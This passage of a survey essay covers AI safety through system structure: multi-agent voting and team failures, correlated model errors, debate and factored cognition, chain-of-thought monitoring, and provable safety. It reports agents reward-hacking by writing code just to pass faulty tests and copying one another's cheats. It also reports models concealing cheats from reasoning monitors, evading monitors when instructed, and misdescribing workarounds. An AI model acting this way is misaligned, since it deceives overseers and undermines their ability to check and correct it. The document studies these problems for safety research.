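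In a smaller experiment, the models also chose how to divide the problem. With enough votes, the system solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers in the test and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is encouraging, but a request to investigate a customer's complaint may not divide into smaller tasks as neatly as multiplication does.

MAKER also relies on a strict format, which lets a program check whether two answers are identical. This works for chess-like moves, but two good paragraphs of legal advice will almost never match word for word, so another model would have to decide whether they mean the same thing, and it could be wrong. MAKER also uses the format to filter answers, discarding any that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. The model's error rate rose to about 10% on answers of more than about 700 tokens, and discarding suspicious answers reduced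 the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent and that no step is much harder than the rest, but one step took 18 votes. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model mistook disk 14, at the bottom of a peg, for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. Two of these answers gave the same illegal move but wrote the resulting position differently, so MAKER counted them as different answers. If they had matched, both votes would have gone to the same wrong answer.

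More votes don't help with a step that the model usually gets wrong. If 40% of votes go to the right answer and 60% to one wrong answer, the right answer wins 23% of the time when a lead of three votes is needed to win, and less than 2% of the time when a lead of ten is needed. One such step among a million would probably make the whole run fail.

Most teams of agents lack this protection. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that agents in a team usually work on different subtasks, so there are no duplicate outputs to compare. The final result depends on every subtask, so errors accumulate as they do along a pipeline.

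### How ordinary teams fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied teams that had no million-fold voting scheme. They collected 1,642 records of seven popular multi-agent systems at work, and found failure rates between 41% and 86.7%. From a close reading of 150 records, they developed a list of 14 kinds of failure, known as MAST, in three groups:

- System design accounts for 44.2% of the failures. For example, an agent ignores part of the task, or does not know when to stop.
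- Misalignment between agents accounts for 32.3%. One agent may fail to ask another for information it needs, or ignore what the other has told it.
- Verification accounts for 23.5%. The team finishes without checking its work, or the check misses the mistake.

Many of these failures fit Leveson's description of accidents that arise from interactions between components, and testing each agent alone would not reveal them. But most of the records come from models of the GPT-4 era, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current systems, though the categories of failure may stay relevant for longer. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examined 3,211 discussions that ended in a wrong answer and found that problems recovering from mistakes and reaching agreement outweighed mistakes in the first round. It left out discussions that ended in a correct answer,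 so it cannot show how often discussion helps.

Failures in a team of language models are hard to trace to their source, even when the messages are readable. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, look for the earliest step at which correcting one action would have turned the failure into a success. Changing one message and replaying the rest of the log doesn't reveal this step, because the change would alter the prompts and tool results that follow. In their tool, AgentLocate, one model proposes where the failure began, several others review the proposal, and the first model is then trained on their comments. In one set of tests, it identified the responsible agent in 52% to 69% of cases, but the decisive step in only 23% to 38%. Investigators of the Tempe crash also had to interpret a log, but each entry had a fixed meaning and they knew the rule that erased the pedestrian's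 tracking history.

### When extra agents help

Comparisons between teams and single agents are often unfair because the team gets more computing time. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gave both the same tools, prompts and overall budget. It tested a single agent and four kinds of team on six benchmarks, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in 260 combinations.

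Averaged over all the benchmarks, teams made almost no difference, but the results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, a single agent scored 34.9% on average and a team with a coordinator scored 63.1%. One agent could read the news while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, a single agent scored 56.8%. Every kind of team did worse, and the worst scored 17.0%. To build a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see.

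The study also reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for a team with a coordinator. These figures are estimates, based on the text in the logs, of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not of how many more tasks fail. Independent agents failed 63.0% of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53.4% that single agents failed. Teams with a coordinator failed 53.7%, almost the same as single agents, but took nearly four times as many turns.

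Even the smaller figure is not evidence against MAKER's kind of redundancy, because the independent agents in this study did not vote. The system joined their outputs, so one agent's mistake went straight into the final answer. The coordinator's results suggest that a checking step can recover the loss, though it adds considerable time.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Using different models might improve voting, because they may make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on existing answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set, with 71 models and 14,042 questions that each had three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. In another set, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were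 42% and 13%.

Models agreed more often on wrong answers when they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. This weakens the case for using one strong model to check another. When a model graded the others in place of the answer key, it tended to overrate models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

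The comparison with random choice exaggerates the problem somewhat. A good exam question has one especially tempting wrong option, and people would often choose it too. If the answer key is wrong, good models will also agree on the correct answer and all be marked wrong. Still, the cause of the agreement makes little difference to a voting system. Knight and Leveson's programmers likewise made the same mistakes on the hard parts of the problem without copying one another.

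The same study simulated a job market in which every firm interviews its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. All the firms advertised the job with the same description, so some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for it. Even so, a second opinion from a different model was clearly much less informative than an independent one.

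### Cheating that spreads

Agents that read one another's work can lose even the independence they started with. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The agent could submit correct code anyway, report the test, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code just to pass the test.

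When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which showed whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, 33% of team agents cheated even though the record was empty. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Single agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

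Once the shared record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting a cheat did not fully stop it from spreading, because the rejected code stayed in the record as a working example for other agents. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing the rejected code.

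Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after that to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

The spread had limits. On a second problem in the same networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a separate experiment, agents moved on to a second problem within the same conversation, and 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat during the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes from the first, the figure fell from 70% to 39%, so the narrower interface removed most of the increase. Warnings also reduced cheating. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents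 to cheat when nobody objected, 12 after one honest agent posted a warning, and 2 after a second warning.

The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the accepted cheat, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. However, Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another study in which an earlier Claude copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. All the tasks were programming problems whose tests honest code could not pass, so the percentages would probably be lower in everyday work. But the experiments show that how a model behaves alone can be a poor guide to how it behaves in a team. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed more generally that models developers judge safe individually can be unsafe in combination.

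### Whether stronger models need the structure

Sutton's argument about hand-built knowledge suggests that hand-built teams will also become obsolete, and there is some evidence that this is happening. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks in a benchmark, adding agents tended to worsen the results. On a set of real software repairs, single agents averaged 52.2%, while the four kinds of team scored between 44.4% and 51.1%. These tests used only 20 repairs per combination, so the smaller differences mean little, but the 45% threshold was the finding that held up best in the study's own statistical checks. As models improve, single agents will pass that threshold on more kinds of task. Meiklejohn (2026) writes in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* that the rise of coding agents had already shown that teams were the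 wrong tool for focused programming.

The threshold is a rule of thumb. It comes from models no newer than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, working in teams that had to share a fixed budget. A company that can afford to run twenty agents in parallel may care more about speed than about the cost of each answer. Stronger models also did better in every kind of team, so the study isn't evidence that teamwork itself gets worse as models improve.

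Cemri and colleagues predicted that better models would not be enough to fix the failures they had catalogued, because even an organisation of capable people can fail if it is badly structured. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes this prediction to support its own design, which relies on repeated work and agreement between agents. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues that stronger models can even make teams less able to correct themselves. In its tests, large models agreed almost completely and corrected very few errors, while small models stayed more independent. It is a position paper, but its explanation is plausible: a capable model gives persuasive reasons for a wrong answer, and the next model accepts them. This would add to the problem of correlated errors, which also grows as models become more accurate.

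Vaid's results support both sides. Claude Opus 5.5 resisted its teammates' example without any special structure, so better training can sometimes replace a safeguard. Within OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, however, a single accepted cheat led 96% of Luna agents and 58% of Terra agents to cheat, and testing either model alone would not have revealed this.

Structure that makes up for a weak model differs from structure that limits what any model can do. A developer who splits a report among five agents because one agent loses track of it can drop the arrangement when a better model arrives. But a rule that an assistant may open only the files its user has permission to read is at least as necessary for a model that is better at finding information.

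## Supervising AI by breaking its work into checkable steps

Splitting up a model's work can also help the people who have to judge it. A city official can tell whether an AI system has added up a column of costs correctly, but may be unable to tell whether its 300-page plan for a new transit network is good. If developers train the system on the official's verdicts, it may learn to write plans that only look good. In the late 2010s, AI safety researchers proposed dividing such tasks until a person could judge every piece. The underlying idea, which they call factored cognition, is that a group can solve a hard problem even if each member works on one small question and sees little of the rest.

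### A tree of questions

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned the idea into a training method called iterated amplification. One of their examples is choosing between two designs for a transit system. Part of the question tree might look like this:

- Which design is better?
  - Which is more useful?
    - Which routes and groups of riders does each serve badly?
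    - How many people will use it, and where are the bottlenecks?
    - How often will it be late or out of service?
  - Which costs more?
    - What did comparable projects cost to build?
    - What will maintenance cost each year?
    - How should the city weigh costs now against costs later?
  - What could go wrong with each?

Someone who can't judge the whole plan may still be able to check what a comparable tram line cost. Combining the answers requires value judgments, such as how much disruption a faster commute is worth. People make these judgments wherever branches of the tree meet.

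Training repeats a short cycle:

1. A person receives a question and splits it into subquestions.
2. Copies of the current model answer the subquestions, and the person combines the answers.
3. The model trains to give the combined answer directly.
4. The improved model answers the subquestions in the next round.

The model's first answers are random and can't help the person, so it can learn only what the person can answer alone. Once it has learned those answers, the person can use them to answer slightly harder questions, and so on. To save labour, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers. Beth Barnes, a safety researcher, explained on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) that the model first imitates a person doing small tasks, then a person with a team of such models. Repeating this should eventually produce a model that matches an enormous tree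 of helpers.

The finished system, however, is not modular. Christiano and colleagues discard the tree after training and expect the model to solve problems in its own way, because treating a problem as a whole can be much more efficient. An engineer can read the questions and answers used in training, but cannot tell from them how the network evaluates a new transit plan.

The first experiments used five toy tasks. One resembles predicting where a card in a deck of 64 will be after many identical shuffles. To find its position after 40 shuffles, the system splits the question into where the card will be after 20 and where a card in that position will be after 20 more. It can look up only the effect of a single shuffle. The model learned all five tasks almost as fast as one trained directly on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, whereas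 the directly trained model needed tens of millions of correct answers.

A hand-written program split up the tasks, so, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the results do not show that people can split up real ones. Accuracy also fell slightly with each level of the tree, because a right answer at one level depends on several right answers below it.

### Film reviews, novels and mathematics

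In an experiment from early 2020, the nonprofit research group Ought tested whether people could judge short arguments for claims about film reviews when each person saw only one step, without the review or the other steps. Participants exposed some false claims because a step looked implausible, but they disagreed so often about which steps were valid that the method was unreliable even for arguments with only a few steps.

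Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried a longer task in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They trained GPT-3 to summarise short sections of a novel, then to summarise those summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. People could grade each stage quickly without having read the book. The final summaries were sensible, but matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of books. GPT-3 was a weak model by current standards, so we can't tell from the low figure how much of the problem came from the splitting. Still, novels are hard to split. An unlocked door in chapter 2 may explain the murder in chapter 30, but someone grading the summary of chapter 2 has no reason to require that it mention the door.

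Mathematics was more promising because the steps of a solution are already written down. In their 2023 paper *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI compared two ways of training a model to grade solutions. One grader learned from whether the final answer was right (outcome supervision), and the other from about 800,000 human labels on individual steps (process supervision). For each problem, each grader looked at up to 1,860 attempts and picked the one it rated highest. The process-supervised grader picked a correct solution for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for the outcome-supervised one. The graders were trained on different sets of solutions, which may explain part of the gap, but process supervision also did better in a smaller controlled experiment.

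### A flaw that nobody can find

Breaking work into checkable steps can produce too many steps to check them all. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation that is short for an AI system can become infeasibly long once it is rewritten in steps that people can judge. If each question splits into ten subquestions, six levels of splitting produce a million small questions.

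Debate avoids checking most of the steps. Two models argue for different answers while a person judges. One model splits its claim into subclaims and the other disputes one of them, and they repeat this until the disagreement is small enough for the judge to settle. In the tree with a million endings, they reach a single ending after six choices.

Debate works only if the honest debater knows which step to challenge. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate with people in all the roles and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this an obfuscated argument.

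Testing whether a number is prime is an example. A computer can quickly establish that a 600-digit number is not prime without finding its factors. Suppose the number is the product of two large primes, but a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. The debater divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The honest debater knows that the argument is wrong, but finding the false claim would mean narrowing down the factor, which may be infeasible for a number that size.

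If the honest debater attacks one of n steps at random, the chance of hitting a single flaw is 1/n, or one in a thousand here. Attacking k different steps raises it only to k/n. The judge could try to deter lying with a heavy penalty. If an undetected lie earns one point and a detected lie costs P points, lying stops paying on average only when

P/n > (n − 1)/n,

which means that P must exceed n − 1, or 999 points in this case. An honest debater who made one careless slip would then risk the same ruinous penalty. The judge can't simply reject long arguments in which nobody has found an error either, because sound arguments also fit that description.

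Barnes and Christiano had no solution and thought the problem might limit amplification as well as debate. MAKER, a voting system, avoided the problem in the Towers of Hanoi because checking every move was feasible.

### Putting a probability on every step

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) changed the second debater's job. A prover still splits the claim into subclaims, but the second debater, called the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and argues that its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, with rewards in every round.

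In the example with the 600-digit number, the estimator can give each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 99.9%. Together, these estimates imply that about one claim is false, which is enough to reject the argument. To win, the prover has to pick a claim for which 99.9% is noticeably wrong. If the prover can't locate the factor either, it has no better estimate for any of the ranges, so it no longer benefits from a flaw that no one can find.

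Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent. One assumption is that people judge the smallest questions correctly. A more restrictive one, called stability, is that a true claim must have a supporting argument whose conclusion barely changes when the probabilities of its subclaims change slightly.

For example, an honest prover might give an argument with 1,000 true steps, all of them essential. If an estimator gives each step a 99.9% chance of being true, each estimate is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, too little for the prover to win a dispute over any one step. But together the estimates suggest that one step is false, so the judge would reject a true conclusion. The theorem does not cover arguments like this. It also concerns the debaters' best available strategies, which real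 models may not learn in training.

### Which tasks divide well

A forecast of how many people will ride a new tram can be fairly stable, because it can draw on ticket sales, surveys and the experience of similar cities, and a slight error in one of these changes the forecast only a little. A single bad step ruins a long mathematical proof, but a program can check every step if the author writes the proof in a formal language. Dividing the work also suits a report with many factual claims, because different people can check different claims against their sources.

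Other tasks depend on how the pieces fit together. One transit planner may choose short platforms to save money while another chooses long trains to carry more passengers. Each choice is sensible alone, but together they leave passengers unable to get off. A security reviewer faces the same problem with an attack that combines three harmless features of a program. Someone can add a subquestion about whether the trains fit the platforms, but only after thinking of the conflict, and the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of parts. Judging a novel's theme or a company's strategy is harder still, because people may not agree on which subquestions would settle it.

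Christiano and colleagues reply that the task doesn't have to be split well. If ten copies of a model working together do 10% better than one, training can build on the improvement. This addresses the concern about inefficiency better than the concern about safety, since a method can improve the average answer while consistently missing the same conflict between two parts.

Many of the tasks that are easiest to break into steps also have final answers that a program can check. For these tasks, most developers trained models directly on the final answers, without asking anyone to judge the steps.

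### Rewards for the final answer

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that results in mid-2023 first convinced his team that it could scale up the training of these models. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes the training method that became common. Developers first show a model examples of long reasoning, then use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the model reached the right answer. The reasoning before the answer can take any form.

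In its January 2025 paper on the model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek described training a first version, R1-Zero, with rewards only for correct final answers and a required format. The model's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek also tried rewarding individual steps, but reported that this was unsuccessful for three reasons: it is hard to define a step in general reasoning, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, and a model in training learns to exploit flaws in the grader.

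DeepSeek's experience is consistent with OpenAI's mathematics results. Lightman and colleagues used their grader to choose among finished solutions, and DeepSeek also found such graders useful for that. But a grader that can rank solutions may still fail when a model trains for a long time to get high scores from it.

### A window nobody planned

The purpose of written reasoning was to get better answers, but it also gave people something to inspect. If an agent writes that it will make a failing test pass by deleting the test, another model that reads the chain of thought can flag it. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to the reasoning caught more than monitors that saw only actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. Access to the reasoning matters most when behaviour looks innocent from outside. For example, when a model does badly on an evaluation,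 its actions may not reveal whether it tried and failed or deliberately held back.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations argued for preserving this window into a model's reasoning. A language model processes each token in a fixed number of layers, so for a long enough calculation it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The text therefore serves as working memory on hard tasks, and a model planning something complicated may be unable to keep the plan out of it. Korbak and colleagues also called the opportunity fragile and asked developers to consider how their training decisions affect it.

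The text is still a much weaker interface than a designed one. MYCIN's explanations were translations of the rules it was using, but nothing forces a language model's answer to follow from its written reasoning. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which the two can come apart, each with its own test:

- The model settles on an answer and then invents a justification. Testers slip a hint into the question, and check whether the reasoning mentions it when the hint changes the answer.
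- The model needs the extra computation that writing provides, but the words do not describe it. Testers alter or remove parts of the reasoning, and check whether the answer gets worse as expected.
- The model hides information in its choice of words. Testers paraphrase the reasoning, and check whether performance drops.

Grading the reasoning can make these problems worse. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run where the reward depended partly on the visible reasoning. Signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with cheating fell by 61%. The share of cheats that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the grader, the model mentioned its cheats about as often as before.

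This is one small run, but it exposes a conflict between two safety plans. Process supervision rewards a model for steps that look right to a grader, and monitoring works best when the model has had no such incentive.

### The window narrows in 2026

In March 2026 OpenAI published an article titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. A model that can't follow an instruction about how to write its reasoning would probably also struggle to disguise that reasoning from a monitor.

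Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could work from the model's reasoning. In tests where the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra followed instructions about the reasoning's style or content 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. When Astra was told to think about anything except a trivia question, it wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning and still answered the question correctly.

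Astra can also do more without written reasoning. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute which suggest that the tasks Astra can handle this way may have become about ten times longer, measured by how long they take people. This weakens the argument from working memory, because the model has to write less down.

Most of the decline in ordinary use came from shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty. When OpenAI compared reasoning of equal length, much of the gap disappeared, but not all of it. In one set of health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning contained a justification seemingly unrelated to that opinion. Yet its final answers acknowledged the influence more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. On coding tasks with a rule that made honest success impossible, Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while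 GPT-5.6 Sol described it more plainly as getting around the rule.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning for a hard task inside unrelated text. When told to evade monitors, Astra did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, though monitors that also saw its actions were much harder to evade. OpenAI released Astra because it behaved better overall. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is encouraging, but some of the drop could come from Astra giving the monitor less to read.

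The causes are only partly clear. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or punish the content of Astra's reasoning directly, so leaving the reasoning ungraded may not be enough to preserve it. A later OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), found that models that predict text better before any further training can do more without writing out their reasoning. Some changes in architecture have the same effect, and reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. The study concludes that models will become harder to monitor by reading their reasoning as they become more intelligent. If so, the problem comes partly from ordinary progress, which developers will not want to give up. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for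 chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) draws much the same conclusion from figures released by OpenAI and Anthropic.

The decline has not been equally steep everywhere. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind calls Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models but still describes its reasoning as legible and informative. They add that the company found the model has no more control over its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro had. But Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro already had more control than any current model, which nobody had noticed because the test did not exist when it came out. The trend continued at OpenAI in November, when the company reported that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded reasoning monitors better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

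Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Davies and Bearman propose five things for developers to report: access for qualified outsiders to the raw reasoning and relevant details of the architecture, how readable the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how much harmful behaviour escapes the monitor, and how much reading the reasoning adds to watching actions alone. Each has appeared in at least one company's reports, but no company publishes all five, and their tests differ, so the results are hard to compare. OpenAI says it will not accept further losses beyond some limit without new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations, but it has not said where the limit is. It is also studying monitors that read a network's internal activity instead of its words.

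## Proving safety from a world model and a specification

People who monitor a model's reasoning start with a finished network and try to find out whether it is safe, which Stuart Russell thinks is the wrong task. In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, a talk to safety researchers, Russell (2024) calls "making AI safe" a conceptual trap and compares it to an alien spaceship landing on Earth and somebody having to make whatever is inside safe for humanity. He wants engineers to build AI so that its safety follows from its construction and, if they do the job right, they don't have to test it at all.

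AI companies often reply that nobody can make such confident statements about their systems. Russell answers with a parody of aviation history in which the industry breeds ever larger birds instead of building aeroplanes. When the regulator points out that the birds keep eating the passengers, the breeders lobby Congress and get the regulations abolished. He argues that the companies chose a technology that makes confident statements impossible, and that the public shouldn't have to accept the consequences.

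Russell's alternative is "well-founded AI", which *Safe AI*, a set of his slides, defines by four requirements. Engineers build the system in a rigorous language that lets them take it apart, and they derive its overall behaviour from its components and how they fit together. The system runs on verified software, and on computers that refuse to run any program without a proof of safety.

Russell's slides include a small program that looks for fake accounts. The programmer writes down how the data arise: honest people have one login, dishonest people have many, and logins with the same dishonest owner recommend one another 99% of the time. The program then uses the observed recommendations to calculate the probability that two logins have the same owner. An engineer who doubts the 99% figure can find the line that sets it and change it. A neural network trained on the same data might catch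 more fake accounts, but it would contain no such line. The drawback, as with expert systems, is that somebody has to know enough about fraud to write the program.

### Many services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed a different way to keep the parts separate. His 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* argues that advanced AI could be a large collection of services, each with a bounded task and limited time and resources, rather than a single agent with long-term goals. To plan a bridge, a city might use one service to propose designs and several others to look for flaws. People would choose a design, and another service would draw up the construction schedule. No service would need a goal that outlasts its own task. AI research would also be done by services, which would develop new systems on request, so no system would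 have to rewrite itself.

Drexler later applied the idea to language models under the name "open agency", with some models proposing plans, others criticising them, and people deciding which to carry out. David Dalrymple, a software engineer, used the same term for a 2022 plan that grew into the UK programme Safeguarded AI.

The standard objection is that integrated agents will outcompete the services. Gwern Branwen had already made this case in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. An agent doesn't have to wait for a person's approval, and it may also learn faster because it can choose which data to look at and which calculations to run. Events have partly supported him. Coding agents now choose their own steps, and single agents tend to beat teams of agents on tasks that one agent can already do fairly well. But companies still give agents bounded jobs and budgets, as Drexler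 hoped.

Drexler's plan has a second weakness that was less obvious in 2019. If the service that designs the bridge and the services that look for flaws are all the same foundation model with different instructions, they may all overlook the same flaw.

### A proof about a water tank

The design called guaranteed safe AI makes room for a part that nobody understands, as long as somebody can prove enough about what it does. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper whose authors include Russell, divide the work among three components:

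- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what people don't know about them. In LeCun's design, by contrast, the world model is a trained network.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces evidence, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

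The evidence may be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't provide such evidence. For example, OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had better theory.

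A small invented case shows how the components fit together. A neural network controls the pump that fills a water tank 10 metres deep. The specification is that the water must never rise above 10 metres. The world model has four assumptions:

- Once a minute, the controller reads the level and decides whether the pump runs for the next minute.
- The pump adds at most 0.3 metres a minute.
- The town draws off between 0 and 0.2 metres a minute.
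- The sensor is wrong by at most 0.1 metres.

The engineers add one rule that the network can't override, which turns the pump off whenever the reading is above 9.5 metres. The verifier then has two cases to check. If the reading is 9.5 or less, the true level is at most 9.6, so even if nobody uses any water the next minute ends at or below

9.5 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 9.9 metres.

If the reading is above 9.5, the pump is off and the level can't rise. A tank that starts at or below 10 metres therefore stays at or below 10 metres, whatever the network outputs. This is the Simplex approach with its safety argument written out. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety uses the same form of argument, with assumed braking limits in place of the pump.

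Each component could still be wrong. If the real pump takes a minute longer to stop than the world model assumes, the level can rise from 9.9 to 10.2 metres and the tank overflows. The proof would still be valid for the pump as modelled.

The specification has a gap too, because a controller that never runs the pump satisfies it, even though the town would then have no water to fight a fire. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026) therefore asks for both a set of behaviours the system must be capable of and a set it may not go beyond. With only the second, a system that refuses every useful task would pass.

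The verifier might have a bug, or it might check the controller's source code while a faulty compiler turns that code into something else.

Dalrymple and colleagues' main remedy for a doubtful world model is to make it conservative, so that it covers more possibilities than engineers expect. If the model allows for a slow pump, the cut-off has to drop to 9.3 metres. The proof then holds for both slow and fast pumps, but the town loses 20 centimetres of storage. No cut-off can deal with rain coming in through an open hatch, because the level then rises even with the pump off. The proof fails in that case, and the engineers learn that the tank needs an overflow pipe.

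If a sensor can stick, the guarantee has to be a bound on the probability of an overflow. If the sensor sticks once in a million hours and nothing else can go wrong, that probability is at most about 0.9% a year.

This approach does well on two of the six safety properties, fault tracing and local repair. If the tank overflows despite a valid proof, at least one assumption on a short written list is false. When the town buys a new pump, an engineer changes one number and runs the verifier again. The approach also offers an answer to Leveson's point that components which each work correctly can still cause an accident together. Gopinath gives a proof, checked in Lean, that if every component meets its own obligations and the rules connecting them are sound, the whole system meets its specification. But the theorem covers only the interactions that someone has written down, and engineers still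 have to show that the real system matches the model.

### What happened to Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a programme to turn these ideas into working tools. It began in mid-2024 with Dalrymple as director and will end in late 2027.

ARIA's original plan had three stages. Mathematicians and programmers would create languages and software for writing world models, specifications and proofs. A second group would receive £18 million to train AI to use them. Other teams would then apply the results to physical systems such as energy networks, and to clinical trials. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams joined the third stage. The plan was to produce a "gatekeeper", which lets an AI system's decision through only if the decision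 comes with a proof of safety. ARIA also hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind such gatekeepers.

Most of that plan has changed. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the second stage shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have selected none of the applicants, because he now expected general-purpose models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. Sutton's argument about hand-built knowledge leads to much the same expectation.

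ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of physical applications, turned to cybersecurity and put the £18 million into the tools. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main page, attributes the change to rapid progress, which had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper can't protect anyone from a person who runs the model without one. Nora Ammann, who took over as director when Dalrymple became an adviser, adds in the revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

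These were sensible responses to events, but they changed what the programme can show. The guarantee would originally have covered an AI system's decisions, but under the current plan it mostly covers software that AI helps to write and verify. A verified firewall is valuable, but it doesn't limit what the model that wrote it does on its next task. One of Ammann's open questions is whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

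The results so far are preparatory. A team highlighted on ARIA's page for its work on drug supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of how the chains work and picked out promising uses, but it has not produced a guarantee for a supply chain in operation.

The cybersecurity work should be easier to judge. ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million, including work on containing AI agents and protecting the code on Android phones. The call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), divides the work into eight-week sprints. A team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent group attacks it for a week, and the last week is for reviewing the results. This is a good way to test a world model because attackers can ignore its assumptions. The first projects were due to start in September 2026, so there has been time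 for only one full sprint.

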